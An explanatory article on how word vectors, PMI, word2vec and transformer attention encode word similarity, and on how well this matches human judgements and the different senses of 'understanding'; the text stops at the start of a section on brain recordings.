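# Do language models understand words as people do? What similarity between word vectors shows, and how models compare with human intelligence

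## Word vectors, language models and five senses of "understanding"

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text as input and computes, for every word or word piece in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways have similar lists. For example, the list for "dog" is closer to the list for "cat" than to the list for "chair". Some people take this as a sign that the model grasps what the words mean, while others say it is only arithmetic. Specialists also disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which roughly half of the language-processing researchers who answered thought that text alone could be enough to give a model some real understanding of language. The disagreement is partly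 about facts about the models, but a good part of it is about the word "understand", which people use for at least five different things.

### Vectors and cosine similarity

Computers usually store these values as floating-point numbers, which, like scientific notation, combine a limited number of significant digits with an exponent that sets the position of the point. In scientific notation, 0.000125 is written as 1.25 × 10⁻⁴; computers use powers of two instead of ten. Weather forecasts and engineering simulations use the same format.

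A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and a word vector, or embedding, represents a word or word piece inside a model. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) print one with 50 entries in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that begins 0.2638, −0.3183, −1.095. Working models use far longer vectors, with 4,096 numbers per word in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean* (2024).

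With only two numbers, a vector is an arrow on graph paper. An earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), supplies counts from Wikipedia of how often certain words turn up near certain others. Two of the columns are enough here:

| | times near "pie" | times near "computer" |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,325 |

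The dot product compares two rows by multiplying the entries in matching positions and adding the results. For "digital" and "information" it is 5 × 5 + 1,670 × 3,325 = 5,552,775. For "cherry" and "information" it is 442 × 5 + 2 × 3,325 = 8,860. The dot product is large when both vectors have large values in the same positions, so it roughly measures similarity, but it also grows with word frequency. If "information" had appeared twice as often in the same contexts, its counts would double, and so would its dot product with every other word.

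Cosine similarity removes that effect by dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|), where |v| = √(v₁² + v₂² + …)

The result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For "digital" and "information" it is more than 0.9999, an angle of less than a tenth of a degree. For "cherry" and "information" it is about 0.006, so the arrows are almost perpendicular. Adding a third column, for the neighbour "data", changes the values only slightly, to 0.996 and 0.018.

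Counts are never negative, so cosines between count vectors stay between 0 and 1. The vectors in a language model also contain negative numbers, so their cosines can range from -1 to 1. Each position in the table's vectors has a name, such as "pie" or "computer", but most positions in the vectors a model learns from how words occur together have no such label. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine that the contents of these vectors seem to be "a grab bag of stuff".

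### From tokens to a chatbot

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". A token need not mean anything by itself, as "h" shows. Each token has an identifying number, which selects one row from a large table of vectors. At this stage the vector is static, so "bat" gets the same one in a report on baseball as in a book about caves.

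The vectors then pass through many layers of calculation. The central operation in each layer is attention, which updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens in the text (in chatbots, those that come before it). Tokens that matter more in context get larger weights. If "baseball" appears earlier, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), the vector for "it" can take up information from "class". The result is a contextual vector, recomputed for each sentence. Findings about static vectors therefore apply to the model's starting point and need not hold for the contextual vectors that later layers produce.

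The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.08 to "that". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation.

Before training, the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, are random. In pre-training, engineers run the model over trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. At each position, a program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. The penalty would be 0.82 if "all" came next in the example and 2.53 if "that" did. The table of word vectors is among the weights, so it changes too, without anyone supplying definitions.

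A pre-trained model continues text plausibly but does little else reliably. Jurafsky and Martin cite a case from early work on OpenAI's GPT models in which the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" drew the continuation "The small dog crossed the road." Post-training turns this base model into a chatbot. Engineers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, on pairs of responses in which people (or another model) have marked the better one, and on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that instruction tuning and preference training change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a detachable filter. A chatbot's answers therefore reflect more than the statistics of web text. Many current models also take in images and sound, which matters for any argument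 that assumes a model has only ever seen words.

### Five senses of "understanding"

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) group accounts of understanding by whether they make it depend on a system's abilities, its internal models, its causal history or its subjective experience. Debates about word meaning add a fifth possibility, that understanding depends on a concept's place in a web of inferences. A system could understand the sentence "the kettle is hot" in some of these senses but not in others.

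In the behavioural sense, a listener understands the sentence if she responds suitably, for example by reaching for a cloth or moving a toddler away from the stove. In the conceptual-role sense, she must also be able to draw the right inferences from it, such as that the kettle is not cold, that any water in it is probably hot too, and that bare metal may burn. A dog that has learned to leave the kitchen when it hears the sentence responds suitably without drawing any of these inferences.

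Reference is the relation between words and what they pick out. It raises two questions here, because "kettle" applies to kettles in general while "the kettle" picks out the one on this stove. In the representational sense, understanding requires an internal state that carries the information that the kettle is hot and helps to steer what the system does. Millière and Buckner call these requirements the information condition and the use condition. They add that a genuine representation can be mistaken, which requires some account of what the state is supposed to track. The last sense is experience, or what it is like to grasp the sentence, perhaps with a faint memory of being scalded.

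An electric kettle could be built with a thermometer and a loudspeaker so that it plays a recording of "the kettle is hot" above 90 degrees. Its internal state carries information about that particular kettle and controls whether the recording plays. If the thermometer sticks and the recording plays when the water is cold, the device has made something like an error, since its designers gave it the job of tracking heat. But it has no conceptual roles, because nothing in it links "hot" to burns or "kettle" to tea.

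A chatbot trained only on text has nearly the reverse profile. It can supply many of the inferences but has no thermometer. Its word "kettle" refers to kettles only if it can inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text, as some philosophers hold it can. Even then, it has no link of its own to the kettle on this stove and must rely on the user for one. People do not always meet all five conditions either. Someone born unable to feel heat or pain can use the sentence correctly without the experience that others attach to it, and a paralysed listener may understand it fully without acting on it.

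Whether models understand words as people do also depends on how people understand them. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) propose that the brain's core language system does only a limited part of understanding. They suggest that deep understanding requires passing information to other regions, which build models of the minds, objects and places a sentence describes and compute perceptual and motor representations. If they are right, human understanding of the kettle sentence is largely representational in the sense above, and much of it happens outside the language system. A language model that matched only the language system would then match only a limited part of human understanding.

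### Two rival inferences

Words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Some people infer that a language model has the meanings because it contains these vectors and computes with them. This inference relies on the vector-similarity account, the view that a word's meaning is, or is captured by, its closeness to other words in a vector space. A related scientific view is quite respectable. Piantadosi (2024) argues that vector-based models, together with classic findings in psychology, give a compelling account of how people represent concepts. If that is right, a system can have concepts in numerical form. But the argument draws on much more than closeness, including reasoning about relations and analogies, so support for it does not automatically justify inferring meaning from a high cosine. Even if an argument from closeness alone succeeded, it would establish only conceptual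 role, or part of it, and not reference or experience.

The opposite inference is that word vectors have no meaning because they are only numbers. Quanta Magazine's article ends with this inference, calling embeddings "just lists of numbers, lost in space". The ethicist David Leslie, whom Keller and Eisenmann quote, holds that language models lack semantics because they "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how likely the strings are to occur together.

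Taken literally, this argument rules out too much. A digital thermometer's log contains only numbers, but it is about the temperature of a room. A brain can also be described in numbers, by listing the firing rates of its cells. The argument therefore needs another premise. Quanta Magazine supplies one by noting that latitude and longitude fix places on the Earth, whereas a word vector's coordinates relate it only to other word vectors. That is a serious argument about grounding, the connection between words and things outside language. But it has little to do with numbers, since it would apply equally to a machine that stored every word as a definition in plain English.

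Another version of the inference, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, is that since the model learned to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all it does. This leaves out post-training and wrongly treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of the system. Keller and Eisenmann compare training to evolution, in which objectives as simple as survival and reproduction led to territorial defence and social bonds. The comparison shows that a simple objective can produce complicated processing, but experiments are needed to establish whether a given model contains any.

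Lin treats the two popular extremes, "thinks like humans" and "understands nothing", as mirror images. He credits current models with "functional understanding" in bounded domains but not with human-like, experiential understanding. This division is sensible, but it mainly separates behaviour from experience, and the hardest disputes about word meaning concern conceptual role and reference, which fall between the two.

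### Performance, competence and the evidence for each sense

Performance is what a system does on a test, while competence is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. Chen and colleagues show the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements, and EQUATION computes the distance as ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Judged by the score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, but it fails when given a time that isn't in its table, while EQUATION still gives an answer. Someone who cares only about behaviour can therefore prefer EQUATION if the test includes new cases. Someone who cares about representation can prefer it without further testing, because it contains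 the relation between time and distance.

A real example is a model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on street directions in Manhattan, described in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025). Its routes were accurate 99% of the time, but when the researchers reconstructed the map its answers implied, they found invented roads and jumps across Central Park. The result comes from one specially trained model and gives no error rate for chatbots, but it shows that a 99% score can reveal little about how a model produces its answers.

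High scores can also come from test questions, or close copies of them, in the training text. Scores can understate understanding too. A chatbot that can work out what follows from a hot kettle may lose the mark because the question required an awkward answer format. Tests designed for people also rest on assumptions about people. A law graduate's examination score is good evidence of legal understanding partly because a graduate who earns it usually has other knowledge and experience too. Chen and colleagues warn that such assumptions may fail for machines. The same caution applies to giving a model a vocabulary test written for six-year-olds.

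Evidence about the inside of a model comes mainly from two tools. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information, say whether the kettle in a story is hot or cold, from the model's internal state. Success shows that the information is there. An intervention goes further: researchers change the internal state from "hot" to "cold", leave the text alone, and see whether the model's advice about touching the kettle changes as predicted. Only then is there evidence that the model uses the information. The senses of understanding call for different mixtures of all this:

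| Sense | Evidence that bears on it most directly | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Tests with new wordings and unfamiliar cases | How the system produces its answers |
| Conceptual role | Inferences the system draws; relations between words, such as robin and bird; match with human judgements | Whether the words connect to anything outside language |
| Reference | The history of the system's words: training text, images, sensors; arguments about which links count | Whether the system can use the words well |
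| Representation | Probes together with interventions | Whether the state has the job of tracking what it tracks |
| Experience | No accepted measure | Nearly everything |

Similarity between word vectors is mainly evidence about conceptual role. The row for experience differs in kind from the others because, as Chen and colleagues note, there is no widely accepted account of subjective experience or of how to measure it. A better vocabulary test will therefore not fill the gap. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, in part because their architecture lacks features that leading theories of consciousness require, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states. Showing that models are not conscious would not settle whether they understand words in the other four senses.

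## How counts of neighbouring words become similar vectors

The vectors for "cat" and "kitten" become similar because the two words appear near the same words, not because a programmer tells the language model that they are related. This reflects the distributional hypothesis, an idea older than language models, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Much of the process that turns neighbouring words into vectors is mathematics that a reader can check by hand.

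The American linguist Zellig Harris argued for something close to the distributional hypothesis in 1954. He observed that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" have almost the same surrounding words, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some, and that the difference in meaning corresponds roughly to the difference in surrounding words. Lenci and Sahlgren quote the passage in *Distributional Semantics* and add that Harris never stated the hypothesis outright. Harris also knew that the correspondence was imperfect. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, repeat his example "bumped into a pole", which can describe a minor accident or a chance meeting with someone from Poland.

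Textbooks prefer the slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", which comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth. Firth (1957) wrote it in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis* while discussing "ass", a word that often follows "you silly". He thought that a word's habitual companions gave part of its meaning. For example, "cows" goes with "milk" in a way that "tigresses" does not. He thought the rest came from grammar, sound and what he called the context of situation, which includes the people and objects present. Harris, by contrast, wanted linguistics to describe language without drawing on anything outside it. Brunila and LaViolette complain that researchers cite the two men together as if they held the same theory.

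In their examples, "silly" and "ass" occur together, whereas "oculist" and "eye-doctor" can fill the same gap in a sentence. Sahlgren (2008) argues in *The distributional hypothesis* that these are separate relations and that a program will find whichever one its counts record. Word vectors are usually built from records of which words occur together, and comparing the vectors identifies words that could replace each other. "Cat" and "kitten" have similar vectors because both occur near "purr", whether or not they ever appear in the same sentence.

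*Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* (Lenci, 2008) separates a weak and a strong version of the distributional hypothesis. On the weak version, a word's meaning, whatever it consists of, influences where the word occurs, so its occurrences are evidence about its meaning, just as a rash is evidence of measles without being the disease itself. On the strong version, meeting a word in many contexts helps to build its meaning in a person's mind, and the pattern of contexts partly constitutes that meaning. The vector-similarity account needs at least the strong version, and perhaps a stronger one, since Lenci's wording allows other things, such as sight and touch, to contribute to meaning. The derivations below favour neither version, because they turn counts into vectors using equations that contain no term for meaning.

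### Correcting the counts for chance

Raw counts give too much weight to common words. "The" occurs near "cat" very often, but it occurs near everything else too. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often a word w and a context c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Suppose a small body of text yields 1,000 word-context pairs. "Cat" is the word in 50 of them, "purr" is the context in 20, and 10 pairs have both. The probability of the pair is therefore 0.01. If the two were unrelated, it would be 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The ratio is 10, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is 2.3. A PMI of 0 means that the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and a negative PMI means that they do so less often. Brunila and LaViolette see a resemblance between PMI and Firth's idea that words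 that habitually occur together have a "mutual expectancy".

A word's PMI values over a set of contexts form a vector. With three contexts and some invented values, the table might look like this:

| | purr | bark | food |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| kitten | 2.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| dog | 0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The cosine of "cat" and "kitten" is 0.99, although the table has no entry for how often those two words appear together. The cosine of "cat" and "dog" is 0.16, far lower than real word vectors would give, because two of the three contexts happen to distinguish the two animals. A cosine always depends on which contexts are counted. If "vet", "fur" and "tail" each added an entry of 2.0 to both rows, the cosine of "cat" and "dog" would rise to 0.71.

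If "cat" and "bark" never occur together, the ratio is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. Most pairs of words never occur together in a finite body of text, as *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (2023) points out, so a real PMI table is full of infinite entries that ordinary linear algebra cannot handle. Researchers often replace every negative value, including the infinite ones, with 0. Levy and Goldberg defend this in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* on the intuitive ground that people easily think of "snow" as going with "Canada" but rarely think of "desert" as not going with it. If only the infinite entries were changed to 0, two common words that never occurred together would look more closely associated than two that did so once, because the second pair would keep its negative score.

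### Latent semantic analysis

The full table that Levy and Goldberg built from English Wikipedia had 189,533 rows and as many columns. Latent semantic analysis, a method from around 1990, shrinks such a table to a few hundred columns, although the columns it starts with usually stand for whole stretches of text instead of neighbouring words. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds the short vectors that reconstruct the original table with the smallest total squared error.

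Four short texts, two about medicine and two about football, illustrate the effect. A 1 means the word occurs in the text.

| | text 1 | text 2 | text 3 | text 4 | compressed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0.71, 0) |
| physician | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.71, 0) |
| hospital | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1.41, 0) |
| goalkeeper | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0.71) |
| striker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0.71) |
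| pitch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1.41) |

"Doctor" and "physician" never occur in the same text, so the cosine of their original rows is 0. After compression it is 1, because both words occur with "hospital" and the best approximation with only two numbers per word merges the two medical texts into one direction. Compression therefore reveals similarities that the raw table lacks. A drawback is that it also makes "goalkeeper" and "striker" identical, because it cannot distinguish a gap in a small sample from a real difference in use.

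Using whole texts as contexts also has a drawback, Sahlgren argues, because nearly any two words can occur together in a long enough stretch of text. He traces the practice to library search, where a document is a natural unit.

### What word2vec computes

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, never builds a table. It gives each word two vectors, one (w) for when it is the word in focus and another (c) for when it is a neighbour. The program moves through the text pair by pair. When it comes to "cat" with "purr" nearby, it takes the dot product of the two vectors and converts it into a probability that the pair is genuine:

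σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · c))

A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and larger products give values closer to 1. The program then moves the vector for "cat" a little way towards the neighbour vector for "purr":

new w = w + η × (1 − σ(w · c)) × c

Here η is a small step size. The middle factor makes the move large when the program gave the genuine pair a low probability and tiny when it gave the pair a probability near 1. Next the program draws k neighbours at random, perhaps "tax" and "seventeen", and moves "cat" away from each of them by η × σ(w · c) × c. It adjusts the neighbour vectors in the same way. Since "kitten" also moves towards "purr", the vectors for "cat" and "kitten" tend to approach each other, although the program never compares them.

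In 2014 Levy and Goldberg worked out where these moves balance. In the example above, the text contains 10 genuine pairs of "cat" and "purr". With k = 5, the 50 appearances of "cat" lead to 250 random draws, and "purr", which makes up 2% of contexts, comes up in about 5 of them. If x is the dot product of the two vectors, the upward moves add up to 10 × (1 − σ(x)) and the downward ones to 5 × σ(x). They cancel when σ(x) / (1 − σ(x)) = 2. That fraction equals e^x, so x is log 2, or 0.69. This is the PMI of 2.30 minus log 5, which is 1.61. In general:

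w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Word2vec therefore factorises a table of PMI values, each reduced by the same constant. That is, it finds two sets of vectors whose dot products reproduce the table's entries. Researchers had been using PMI to measure word association since about 1990, long before word2vec.

The equation describes the best possible result of training, and it holds exactly only if each dot product can take its best value without affecting the others. According to *InfiniteWalk* (2020), the proof assumes vectors at least as long as the vocabulary, though later work relaxes that assumption. In practice, word2vec vectors have a few hundred numbers. Using 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and k = 5, Levy and Goldberg found that vectors of 500 numbers missed the best possible value of the training objective by 36%, and vectors of 1,000 numbers by 7%.

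*Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) approximates word2vec's objective as a sum of squared errors that gives frequent word pairs more weight, so most of the inaccuracy falls on rare pairs. In Levy and Goldberg's tests, plain singular value decomposition of a PMI table did at least as well as word2vec on word similarity but worse on analogies, and they suspected that the weighting was the reason.

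### Why "king − man + woman" lands near "queen"

Analogies helped make word vectors famous. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", number by number, and adding the vector for "woman" often gives a vector close to that for "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a model that treats each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female. The model's main assumption is that each attribute multiplies the chance of finding a given neighbour by its own factor, whatever the word's other attributes are.

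Suppose royalty makes "throne" 20 times as likely to appear near a word, and being female halves the chance. Setting "man" at 1, the four words get these values:

| | relative chance of "throne" nearby | logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 0 |
| king | 20 | 3.0 |
| woman | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| queen | 10 | 2.3 |

In the logarithms, king − man + woman is 3.0 − 0 − 0.7 = 2.3, exactly the value for "queen". In the raw chances, it is 20 − 1 + 0.5 = 19.5, while the value for "queen" is 10. The rule works for PMI because PMI is a logarithm, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If the same independence holds for every neighbour, the rule holds for the whole PMI vectors and for compressed vectors that keep a direction for each attribute. Korchinski and colleagues prove that with PMI the rule is exact in their model, however strong the attributes are. With the raw ratios, it holds only under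 narrow conditions, including weak attributes of nearly equal strength.

The researchers tested the idea on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies, many of them grammatical, such as hand : hands :: rat : rats. Vectors built from logarithms did better than vectors built from the raw ratios. They also deleted the direct counts for the pairs being tested, such as "king" with "queen", and accuracy hardly fell. The model predicts this, because an attribute like "female" affects a word's counts with thousands of other words, and deleting a few counts leaves most of that effect intact.

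Other derivations reach the same arithmetic from different premises. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives an exact condition on the co-occurrence statistics, which requires, among other things, that a frequency-adjusted PMI be the same for every pair in the relation. *Analogies Explained* (2019) starts from paraphrase, where one word can stand in for a group of others, and states the error terms explicitly. In all of these results, the vectors follow the rule to the extent that the text has the required regularity. Korchinski and colleagues give "bank" as an example of a word that fits their own model poorly, because its counts mix several meanings.

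The usual analogy test also overstates how well the vector arithmetic works, because the program is not allowed to answer with any of the three input words. The point king − man + woman lies exactly as far from "king" as "woman" lies from "man". That distance is short because English speakers use "man" and "woman" in very similar ways, so the word nearest to the point is often "king" itself. With "king" excluded, the answer is the nearest remaining word. This may be "queen" merely because "queen" was already close to "king", with little contribution from the step from "man" to "woman". Korchinski and colleagues search the whole vocabulary when they measure accuracy, so an input word that comes nearest counts as an error. A score measured this way is better evidence for the arithmetic than one that depends on excluding the input words.

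### From one vector per word to one per sentence

The vectors described so far in this section are static, meaning that each word has a single vector for all its uses. *Distributional Semantics and Linguistic Theory* (Boleda, 2020) describes this as the predominant approach in this tradition, even for words like "post-doc", which can mean a person or a period of time. The counts for "bank" likewise combine neighbouring words from passages about rivers and passages about loans.

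Transformers, the networks behind current language models, get round this with attention. The weights in its mixture come from a score for each pair of tokens:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

Here x_i is the vector being revised and x_j is the vector of a token in the context. W_Q and W_K, the query and key matrices, are tables of weights that the model learns in training, and d is the number of entries in each vector after multiplication by its matrix. These matrices make the score quite different from a cosine, which always measures likeness and is the same in both directions. The score can be high for two words that are not alike, such as a pronoun and the noun it stands for, and low for the same two words in reverse.

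A toy model shows the rest of the calculation. The first number in each of its vectors stands for water and the second for money, so "bank" is (1, 1), "river" is (2, 0), "savings" is (0, 2) and "the" is (0, 0). When the model revises "bank" in "the river bank", the scores are 0 for "the", 2 for "river" and 1 for "bank" itself. The model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. It then multiplies each word's vector by its weight and adds the results, which gives (1.58, 0.24). (A real model first multiplies each vector by a third learned matrix, the value matrix.) Adding this mixture to the old vector for "bank" gives (2.58, 1.24).

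In "the savings bank", with matching scores, the result is (1.24, 2.58). The cosine between the two vectors for "bank" has fallen from 1 to 0.78. A real layer runs many such calculations in parallel with different matrices, then transforms each vector further.

The mathematics of counting applies only partly to these models. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend it by treating the entire preceding text as the context. Their table records only whether a word ever follows a context in the training text, with each column adjusted so that its average is zero. They argue that next-token prediction leads a model to factorise this table approximately, without constructing it. "The organism that grows roots is" and "The organism that has green leaves is" can both precede the names of plants, so plant names get similar rows and similar vectors.

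The argument assumes vectors at least as long as the vocabulary, very long training, and a network flexible enough to give each context any vector. Working language models use vectors much shorter than their vocabularies. The third assumption leaves attention out of the analysis, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis list the role of the transformer's architecture as an open problem. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, they still found groups of related words by combining several of the main directions in its vectors. On simpler training sets, single directions mostly made no sense to a human reader.

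### From similar use to similar vectors

Levy and Goldberg's equation fixes the dot product of a word vector with a context vector. It does not directly fix the angle between two word vectors, and they wrote that they knew of no formal proof that word2vec gives similar words a high dot product. In the extreme case, however, if "cat" and "kitten" had exactly the same PMI with every context and the vectors reproduced the table perfectly, the difference between the two word vectors would have a dot product of 0 with every context vector. If the context vectors together cover every direction in the space, only a vector of zeros has this property, so "cat" and "kitten" must have identical vectors.

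Real words are never used identically, but the argument also applies to words used in similar ways. If two rows of the table differ only slightly, the words' vectors also differ only slightly, as long as the context vectors vary enough in every direction. If the context vectors barely vary in one direction, two words' vectors can be far apart in that direction while their products with every context vector stay almost the same. Similar use therefore produces similar vectors under conditions that a trained model meets only approximately.

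All of this assumes, rather than shows, that words used in similar ways have similar meanings. This assumption is the distributional hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed even in simple cases. Boleda describes a study that built separate vectors for each year from 1850 to 2009. The cosine between "gay" in 1900 and "gay" in later years was still about 0.75 in the late 1970s but had dropped to about 0.3 by 2000, as the sense "homosexual" displaced "cheerful". Another study followed an online community of football fans from 2011 to 2017 and found a shift in the vector for "stubborn", although the word's meaning had not changed. The vector shifted because in 2017 the fans mostly used the word about their new coach.

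## How well vector similarity matches human judgements of meaning

Counting methods give similar vectors to words that are used in similar ways. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether these vectors also reflect similar meanings by giving people and programs the same words and comparing their answers. The programs have improved a great deal, but their scores depend heavily on what people were asked to judge.

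### Synonyms and associates

Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais made the best-known early comparison in *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (1997). They used 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign applicants to American universities. In a typical question, the applicant chooses which of "imposed", "believed", "requested" and "correlated" is closest in meaning to "levied". Landauer and Dumais ran latent semantic analysis on 4.6 million words of text, then chose the option whose vector had the highest cosine with the target word's vector. This method got 64.4% of the questions right, while a large sample of applicants averaged 64.5%. Guessing would get 25%.

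Despite this score, latent semantic analysis measured similarity of meaning rather loosely. Lake and Murphy, in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2021), cite a list of the words it placed nearest to "dog", which includes "collie" but also "barked", "wagging", "leash" and "kennel". It also gave "saddle" a higher similarity to "horse" (0.91) than it gave "horses" (0.83). Words like "leash" and "saddle" are associated with dogs and horses but don't mean anything similar. Lake and Murphy point out that someone who calls an SUV a minivan still has a fair idea of what both words mean, while someone who confuses "SUV" with "wheel" has seriously misunderstood them, even though every SUV has wheels.

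Psychologists distinguish similarity, as between "cup" and "mug", from association, as between "cup" and "coffee". Felix Hill, Roi Reichart and Anna Korhonen built *SimLex-999* (2015) to separate the two. About 500 people rated 999 pairs of words, with instructions to score similar pairs high and pairs that were only associated low. "Clothes" and "closet" got 1.96 out of 10, but had scored 8.00 in an older collection that did not separate the two relations. The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.67 on average, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The best word vectors of the time correlated with the human scores at only 0.41.

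Training on more text helped. Lake and Murphy examined a version of word2vec trained on 630 billion words, and its nearest neighbours for "dog" were "dogs", "puppy", "pup", "canine", "pet", "doggie", "beagle", "dachshund" and "cat". The choice of text matters too. The same kind of model trained on film subtitles gave a mixture of associated words for "elephant", much as latent semantic analysis had for "dog". Models trained on small collections of subtitles also did well at predicting priming, the effect by which people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one. A single cosine cannot match people's judgements of both similarity and relatedness, because they rate "clothes" and "closet" near the bottom of the scale for similarity and near the top for relatedness.

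### Similarity in a chosen respect

People can also judge words on one quality at a time. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size, for example, but alligators are much more dangerous. Gabriel Grand, Idan Blank and colleagues tested whether word vectors preserve such distinctions in a 2022 study that the McGovern Institute's *What words can convey* describes. Volunteers scored words on scales such as small to large, safe to dangerous and wet to dry. The researchers then took vectors of 300 numbers, built from co-occurrence counts, and drew a line through the space from "small" to "large". A word's position on the line is

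position = v · (large − small) / |large − small|

where v is the word's vector. With invented vectors of two numbers, suppose that large − small is (2, 0), dangerous − safe is (0, 2), "dolphin" is (3, 1) and "alligator" is (3, 4). Both animals are at 3 on the size line, but they are at 1 and 4 on the danger line. Their cosine is 0.82, which reveals neither fact.

Across more than 50 combinations of category and scale, the vectors gave word orderings similar to the volunteers'. Counts of neighbouring words therefore contain a good deal of information about size and danger, but the researchers had to choose the ends of each line to extract it. The study supports the idea that word vectors contain knowledge about things, but it is evidence against using the overall closeness of two vectors to summarise that knowledge.

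### Hyena, radish, somersault

*Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models* (De Deyne, 2024) used judgements from 40 fluent English speakers about which two nouns in a set of three, such as "hyena", "radish" and "somersault", were most closely related. The speakers agreed to a surprising degree across 100 such triads, even though the nouns were drawn largely at random. When the researchers split the speakers into two halves, the choices of one half correlated with those of the other at more than 0.90. People should disagree about such triads if the philosopher Nelson Goodman was right that any two things are alike in endlessly many ways, so that calling them similar says little until someone specifies a respect.

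De Deyne compared these choices with ratings from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model rated how related each pair of words in a triad was, from 0 to 20, with the three words presented in all six orders. In two further sets of triads, all three words came from a single category, either concrete (such as fruits or vehicles) or abstract (such as emotions or sciences). The last column of the table comes from a network of word associations, built by asking thousands of people which words come to mind when they read a given word.

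| Correlation with people's choices | word2vec | GPT-4 | Association network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random triads | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Concrete triads | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Abstract triads | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Squaring a model's correlation with human judgements gives the share of the variation in those judgements that the model accounts for. On the random triads, word2vec accounted for 27% and GPT-4 for 71%. The human averages contain some noise, but with agreement of 0.90, a perfect model could still reach a correlation of about 0.95.

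GPT-4's score is based on ratings the model wrote after describing how the words might be connected, rather than on cosines between vectors. For "clown" and "rabbit", it described a magic show in which a clown pulls a rabbit out of a hat. The result is therefore evidence about GPT-4's behaviour, and its internal vectors may or may not show the same pattern. GPT-4 was also trained on images and human feedback, so the result doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

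The model could also rate similarity and relatedness separately, whereas a single cosine mixes the two. In separate runs, De Deyne asked it for similarity, with an example that rated "cold" and "hot" 4 out of 20, and for relatedness, with an example that rated the same pair 19. Its similarity ratings predicted people's choices better for concrete triads, while its relatedness ratings did so for random ones. The older GPT-3.5 did consistently worse, often because it failed to find a connection between weakly related words.

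### Words in the brain

A match between ratings does not show whether people's brains represent words in a similar way. In the preprint *A geometric foundation for word meaning in the brain*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parallelograms that make "king − man + woman" land near "queen". While people listened to podcasts, they recorded single neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in two parts of the frontal lobe, the anterior cingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex. Each neuron's response to a word can be treated as a number, so the responses of many neurons form a vector.

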